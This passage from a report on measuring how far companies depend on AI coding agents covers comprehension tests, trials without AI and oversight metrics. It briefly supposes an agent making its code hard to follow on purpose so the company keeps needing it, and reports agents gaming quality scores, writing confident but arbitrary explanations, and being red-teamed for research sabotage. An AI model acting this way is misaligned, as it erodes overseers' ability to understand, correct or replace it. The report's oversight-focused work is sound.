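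Later drills should use the same number of people and a similar mix of requests, with new hard cases each time. A company should run its first drill before handing a process to agents. Otherwise, it won't be able to tell whether a poor result reflects lost skill or a job that people always did badly.

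## Deciding whether the readings show deepening dependence

After a year of testing, some of a company's results will probably be worse than they were at the start. The company then has to decide which changes matter and what could have caused them.

### What leaving out intent gains and loses

Suppose changing the billing service without AI now takes engineers twice as long as it used to. The agent may have deliberately made its code hard to follow so that the company would keep needing it. Its training may have rewarded code that passed tests quickly, whether or not people could read it. Or the code may be easy to follow, but the engineers stopped reading it because approving it was easier. The engineers have the same difficulty working without AI in all three cases, so the slowdown counts equally as evidence of dependence.

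The main advantage of this indicator is that it doesn't depend on what the AI intends. Managers who disagree about whether an AI can want anything can still agree that changing the code it wrote now takes twenty hours instead of ten. An AI might also hide its aims by giving innocent answers, but those answers wouldn't reduce the time needed to change its code.

The disadvantage is that the indicator can't tell the causes apart, and they call for different remedies.

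| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obscures its code on purpose | Its code is clear except where clarity would help someone replace it | Take the agent off the code and investigate it as a security problem |
| Training rewarded quick results | The agent writes code that is hard to follow for every team | Change its instructions or its training, or use another agent |
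| People find it convenient not to read | Outsiders can follow the code, but its owners can't explain it | Give engineers time to review, and check that they understand |

Convenience is the explanation with the best evidence so far. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), the GitHub Copilot experiment, one participant passed all 13 tests of the finished code but scored 5 out of 13 for understanding the codebase. The participant described the work as little more than copying and pasting Copilot's first answer. Oertel and colleagues found that participants who relied heavily on the AI and engaged little with the task understood their code significantly less.

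The evidence about training is less direct. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, describes research in which some kinds of training made models' answers longer without making them better, but notes that this research didn't look at code quality. Deliberate obscurity is the most alarming cause and has the least evidence. It is also hard to rule out, because an agent that obscured everything equally would look just like a badly trained one.

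### Two teams whose agents do equal shares of the work

P and Q are invented teams that each maintain a service written by an agent. Their readings were identical a year ago. Comprehension is the share of answers that pass the test, and the hours are averaged over the tasks that engineers finish without AI.

| | Both teams at the start | Team P a year later | Team Q a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
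| Churn | 4% | 7% | 4% |
| AI share of maintenance | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Comprehension | 70% | 68% | 45% |
| Hours per task without AI | 10 | 10 | 22 |
| Tasks abandoned | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

P's engineers use agents far more than they did, but they could stop, because they understand their service about as well as before and can still change it in ten hours. The version history alone would make P look like the worrying team, since its churn has nearly doubled while Q's hasn't changed, and agents do the same share of the maintenance in both. P's extra churn may come from its engineers trying out designs and throwing some away.

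Q's engineers couldn't stop using AI as easily as P's. Suppose each team has three engineers who work 35 hours a week, and ten ordinary changes are waiting when the AI goes away. P's engineers finish all ten within a week. Q's need about a week and a half to finish seven, plus whatever time they spend on the three they abandon. Q's churn may even be steady because its engineers don't understand the code, since people tend to leave such code alone.

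Ten tasks are a small sample. If task times vary as much as they did in METR's first trial, the true slowdown at Q could be between 1.2-fold and fourfold, and the three abandoned tasks could be due to chance. The comprehension scores are more precise if each combines four quarterly tests. A year-on-year change then has a margin of error of about 14 points, so Q's 25-point drop is very probably real, while P's 2-point drop could easily be due to chance. The evidence of deepening dependence at Q is strong because it comes from two quite different tests.

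The table leaves out how long tasks take with AI, because faster agents would raise the ratio of hours without AI to hours with it in both teams. The AI share would be more informative if the company also had the same figure for human-written files of similar age, as in Sawada and colleagues' matched comparison.

### When dependence becomes entrenchment

Q depends on AI more than it did a year ago, but it may not be entrenched. If its service only picks the photographs for the company's careers page, the company can delete the service and post the photographs by hand. Q is entrenched only if the service is critical and slow to replace.

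According to *Disposable Implementations* (Treude, 2026), the programmer Kanat-Alexander uses four factors to judge whether software is durable or disposable: the harm a failure would do, the number of people and systems that rely on the software, the cost of rewriting it and the cost of maintaining it. Coding agents mainly reduce the cost of writing a replacement, but somebody still has to check it, connect it to other systems and move the existing data across.

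A company can compare how long it can wait for a necessary change to a service with how long its people would need, without AI, to relearn the service or replace it. If they need longer than the company can wait, the company is entrenched, at least for that service.

Suppose Q maintains the billing service, so the company can wait a month at most. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly advises teams that no longer understand their own systems to have one or two senior engineers relearn them full time and to pause new features for two or three quarters. The two or three quarters is a practitioner's estimate, not a measurement, but if it is roughly right, the company is entrenched unless it can install a ready-made billing package within the month.

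### The comparison with compilers

Programmers write code that people can read, and a compiler turns it into machine instructions that hardly anybody looks at. Few people consider this a dangerous loss of understanding. If AI agents come to play the same role as compilers, people will need to understand only the specification, which describes what a program should do. Testing whether they understand the code would then measure the wrong thing.

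Di Santi (2026), in *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, argues this in detail and points out that something similar has already worked. Developers using GeneXus, a tool for building business software, maintained a description of their data and rules. The tool generated code from it in languages such as Cobol and Java, and the developers didn't read that code. Di Santi proposes that people maintain requirements, interfaces and tests in the same way, while an agent writes the program directly in a low-level form. In one of his experiments, AI wrote ten access-control programs from one specification, each without reference to the others. All ten passed the same tests, which included 1,000 randomised requests.

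But an agent, unlike a compiler or GeneXus, doesn't follow fixed rules. Di Santi accepts that an agent can break the specification unnoticed, because nobody reads what it writes, and that a specification can leave out something important. Either failure could have caused the double charges.

A proof can rule out code that breaks the specification, but it can't supply a rule that the specification's author forgot. *Djinnlang* (2026) presents a programming language with an AI model inside its compiler. A person writes the specification, the model writes the code and a proof that the code satisfies it, and a checker returns anything that fails. Kleppmann argued for trusting code on this basis, and such a proof does make reading the code largely unnecessary.

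People may also be worse at reading specifications than this argument assumes. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 programmers looked at short functions with assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of the result. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve, and they felt equally confident about both.

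One of the paper's examples shows why the errors are easy to miss. A function checks whether any two numbers in a list are close together. The assertion is meant to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it does this by skipping every pair with equal values, so two identical numbers don't count as close. The assertions in the experiment came from older models, and the programmers had never seen the functions before. People who wrote a specification themselves would probably do better.

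The compiler objection therefore succeeds where people know a complete specification well and an independent checker confirms that the program meets it. A company in that position should test its engineers on the specification instead of the code. It still depends on AI to turn a changed specification into a program. A company can keep a copy of an ordinary compiler for decades, but it can keep an AI model only if it can run one on its own machines.

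### Rebuilding code instead of learning it

An agent may be able to write a new billing service faster than an engineer can read the old one. On this view, a company should keep the requirements, tests and design decisions, and have an agent write a new program whenever something needs to change. Regeneration, as Treude calls this, could also remove years of accumulated mess, which agents might otherwise add to.

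In an early example described by Treude, agents replaced 86 connected services, about half a million lines of code, with a single program. The team ran the same tests on both versions, after discarding its first set of generated tests because they checked nothing. In a smaller early experiment by Bartz-Beielstein, Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt a deleted 239-line module three times from records of its purpose and intended behavior. All three versions passed all 37 checks.

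Old code can contain knowledge that nobody wrote down. Treude imagines a service whose engineers added a safeguard for retrying failed transactions after an incident, but never documented or tested it. An agent that rebuilds the service from the documents leaves the safeguard out. Every test still passes, so the company doesn't discover the omission until transactions fail again.

Good records reduce this risk, but people then have to maintain them. In Bartz-Beielstein's experiment, the records came to 805 lines, including 453 lines of code for the checks, which is 3.4 times the length of the module. A company that regenerates everything might have more material to understand than before, although that material could be easier to read.

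*Using AI agents in long-lived software projects* accepts regeneration for throwaway programs but rejects it for systems that have to last decades. That distinction is reasonable for now. Small, well-documented parts that do little harm when they fail are good candidates for regeneration, and engineers have little reason to study their code.

Regeneration doesn't solve the problem of dependence on AI, though, because it works only while an agent is available to rebuild the code. A company that relies on it has replaced its need for people who understand the code with a need for AI. The company can measure how serious this dependence is by deleting a module from a copy of the system and timing engineers as they rebuild it from the records without AI.

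### Explanations on demand

An agent can explain any file at any hour, as many times as an engineer asks. A colleague who wrote the code years ago may have forgotten it or left the company. If engineers can always get a good explanation within a minute, it seems wasteful to make them remember how the code works.

If the AI becomes unavailable, so do its explanations, unless somebody has saved them. Saved explanations help only if they are right and people learn from them. Kaufman and Murali showed people most of their assertions with a written explanation and the rest without one, and found no overall benefit from the explanations. The odds of a correct judgement were about 42% lower with poor explanations than with accurate ones. Poor explanations also made people more confident than no explanation did (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99). The explanations, like the assertions, came from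 older models. Today's models probably write more accurate explanations, but a rare mistake in a usually reliable explanation may be harder to catch.

Tavantzis and colleagues report that software developers see AI as a cause of cognitive debt and also as a way to reduce it. The other evidence fits this view. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, novices who had to explain the AI's code in their own words were far better at repairing it afterwards, and mathematicians used an AI model to help them learn the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. In both cases people had to use what they had learned. Participants in *Faster but Not Wiser* who only asked Copilot for explanations found them shallow.

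So the objection is right that AI can restore understanding as well as reduce it, but the tests are still needed. After engineers have spent a week using AI to study the billing service, the company can turn the AI off and see what they can do.

### Old systems and newer models

Banks and governments still run programs whose authors retired long ago, and they coped with this before any AI wrote code. Storey agrees that the problem is old. Developers have long used libraries they didn't fully understand and copied answers from websites, and no single person understands all of a large system. But she thinks the gap in understanding can now grow faster and is harder to detect.

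This is a good objection to any claim based on a single low score, since a comprehension score of 45% may be normal for a ten-year-old service. But the objection doesn't explain why team Q fell from 70% to 45% in one year, or why a team might score much lower on AI-written files than on human-written files of the same age.

An organisation that can neither change nor replace an old system is already entrenched, though not because of AI. It can also become dependent on AI even if AI wrote none of the original code. If agents take over a 30-year-old payroll program and the last engineer who knew it retires, the company depends on the agents to keep its payroll running. Tests should therefore include old human-written code that agents now maintain.

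A more hopeful argument is that AI-written code will become easier to maintain as models improve. Kadam compared 13 current models and found that the more capable ones wrote more maintainable code. The software developer Heath argues that companies have a reason to want clear code even if people stop reading it. Agents navigate a codebase largely by searching for likely words, so strange names and scattered logic slow them down and cost money. Treude cites an informal experiment by Edwards-Alexander in which tidying a 17,000-line agent-written file reduced by 83% the amount of text an agent had to process to make the same later change. The signs of levelling off in GitClear's data would also fit with models improving.

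This objection may well be right about legibility, but that doesn't mean people will understand more. If every file takes half as long to read but there are four times as many files, reading them all takes twice as long. People also have less reason to read any of them when agents are reliable.

A company can check whether clearer code is helping by having outsiders make changes to the newest AI-written code each year. If the outsiders need fewer hours over time while the team needs as many as before, the code is getting easier to change, but the team is losing its advantage over them.

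### Better scores without better understanding

Once a company rewards a score, people and agents will find ways to raise it, some of which won't make the code easier to understand. An instruction to raise the score may be enough to cause this, even without bad intent.

Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026), in *From Cosmetic to Structural*, had an agent tidy up 24,620 competition programs twice, once using its own judgement and once with a tool that showed the CodeHealth score and the faults behind it. With the tool, the share of attempts that raised the score and still passed every test rose by 21 to 26 percentage points. The agent also did more restructuring and relied less on superficial edits like renaming variables, so it wasn't just gaming the score.

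But the agent introduced new faults in how parts of the programs depended on each other. It also did worse with the tool than without it on the lowest-scoring programs, which most need help (those below about 4.9 in C++ and 7.1 in Python). The experiment can't show whether people would find the new versions easier to change, because CodeHealth was both the agent's target and the researchers' main measure of quality.

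Other research has found similar problems. In *REFINE* (2026), all three AI models tested reduced the number of code smells but didn't consistently improve other measures of maintainability. Kadam's review describes fixes that passed an automatic checker but didn't satisfy human reviewers, and models that learned to write trivial code because it scored well. In his own comparison of methods, repeatedly sending a checker's reported issues back to the model reduced the number of issues, but an AI judge rated the resulting code lower for every model.

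Measures of comprehension can be gamed too. An agent could write a confident page of reasons for every file in the billing service, even for choices it made arbitrarily. A manager who counts documented files would see 100%, but an engineer could recite a page without being able to predict what a change would do. Tavantzis and colleagues warn that code reviews reveal missing understanding only if reviewers ask about the reasoning and assumptions behind the code. For example, a reviewer could ask whose invoice would change if somebody deleted a condition, which an engineer who had only memorised the agent's page would struggle to answer.

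Kadam recommends using at least one measure that nobody has tried to optimise, and having people review a sample of the code. A company could let its agents see CodeHealth scores but judge the results by how long outsiders take to make a change. The trial without AI is the hardest measure to game because a change either works or it doesn't, as long as the engineers don't choose their own tasks.

### Where the indicator fits among measures of oversight

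AI companies have a particular reason to care about this, because AI increasingly writes the code they use to develop and test new AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking that change. They define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The *oversight gap* is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it actually gets:

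oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

They also use the term *oversight capacity* for people's ability to provide oversight, which depends on their understanding as well as on staff and tools. Capacity can go unused, for example when a company decides that reviews take too long. Tests of comprehension and of maintenance without AI measure part of this capacity. The amount of AI-written code mostly affects the demand for oversight, since more code needs more checking.

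None of the 14 metrics directly tests whether people understand the code. The table shows the five that come closest.

| Metric | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | How often a company's safeguards catch an AI under orders to sabotage research | Whether people could have caught it without AI tools |
| Staff survey | How much AI speeds up people's work, by their own account | Whether they could do the work alone |
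| Time use | Hours spent on tasks such as reviewing AI's work | What reviewers learn from it |
| Defects by level of review | The share of AI-written outputs with faults, and when people found them | Whether the reviewers could explain or repair the code |
| Headcount | The number, seniority and performance of researchers | What they know about particular systems |

Chan and colleagues count only red-teaming, the staff survey and headcount as measures of oversight capacity. Yet they warn that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge of codebases they need to spot errors. None of the three metrics covers that knowledge, but a company could measure it with little extra work. The defect metric already uses a random sample of pull requests, so the company could ask whoever approved each one to predict the effect of a small change to it.

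Oversight can also improve while dependence deepens. A company might narrow its oversight gap by having one AI check another's work, but its people would then need AI both to write the code and to find out whether it was safe. Chan and colleagues are concerned with whether oversight keeps up, and may reasonably count such a tool as progress. A company that also wants to measure its dependence should report what its reviewers catch with and without AI.

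### What to test and when to look closer

A company can't test everything, so it should start with the services that matter most. O'Reilly suggests reading every line of code that controls logins, permissions or payments, or that can destroy data. For other code, it suggests asking whether a fault would stop the service for more than 15 minutes, and whether people can undo a change without manual work. These limits are starting points, because even a one-minute outage may be too long for a trading system.

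The quarterly comprehension test already draws more heavily on these critical services. It should also include old human-written files that agents have taken over, and a few from everywhere else in case the company has misjudged what is critical. Once a year, engineers should make at least 16 changes to critical services without AI.

The table sets out what should prompt a closer look.

| Change over a year | Next step |
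|---|---|
| Churn or duplication rises, and nothing else changes | Ask the team why |
| The AI share rises mainly for AI-written files | Put more of those files in the next comprehension test |
| Nobody touches a critical file while related files keep changing | Include it in the next comprehension test |
| Comprehension falls by 15 points or more | Run a trial without AI within a month |
| Fewer than two engineers can explain a critical file | Have engineers make an ordinary change to it without AI that week |
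| Hours without AI rise by half, or engineers abandon a task on a critical service | Bring in outsiders to find the cause, and start recovery |

The thresholds of 15 points and 50% more hours are close to the smallest changes that tests of this size can detect. A company with more results can use lower thresholds. Between tests, O'Reilly suggests watching for incident reviews in which the team needs more than half an hour to understand what happened, and for services whose data flow no engineer can explain within ten minutes. Nobody seems to have checked how well these signs predict trouble, but recording them takes almost no extra work.

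### Restoring the ability to work without AI

Team Q's results would fall under the last row of the table. If the outsiders' times show that the code itself is the problem, an agent can do much of the cleanup, as long as the company judges the result by how many hours people need to work on the code rather than by a score the agent can see.

If the problem is lost knowledge, Q's engineers could make the next ten ordinary changes by hand, in pairs, starting with the code that handles money. They could ask an AI to explain the code but not to write it. They will ship features more slowly for a while, and unless managers openly accept that, the engineers will go back to approving whatever the agent writes.

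Tavantzis and colleagues recommend using code review to check that people understand a change before it is merged, so that the problem doesn't come back. O'Reilly describes an engineer who doesn't submit an agent's code until passing a five-question quiz on it. For critical services, a colleague should write some of the questions, because an agent that misunderstood the task may repeat its mistake in the quiz.

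Some services will be too large to relearn in a reasonable time, but the company can make them less critical or easier to replace. It could move the code that calculates charges into a small program that two engineers can know thoroughly, and leave invoice design to the agent. It could also keep a simple way to bill customers by hand and practise using it. Until it has done one of these, it should stop agents from adding features to the service, because each new feature gives people more to learn.

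To show that the recovery has worked, engineers have to make new changes without AI, and they shouldn't all be the people who led the recovery. Cleaner code or new documents aren't enough. For team Q, the target is an average of about ten hours per task, with no tasks abandoned.
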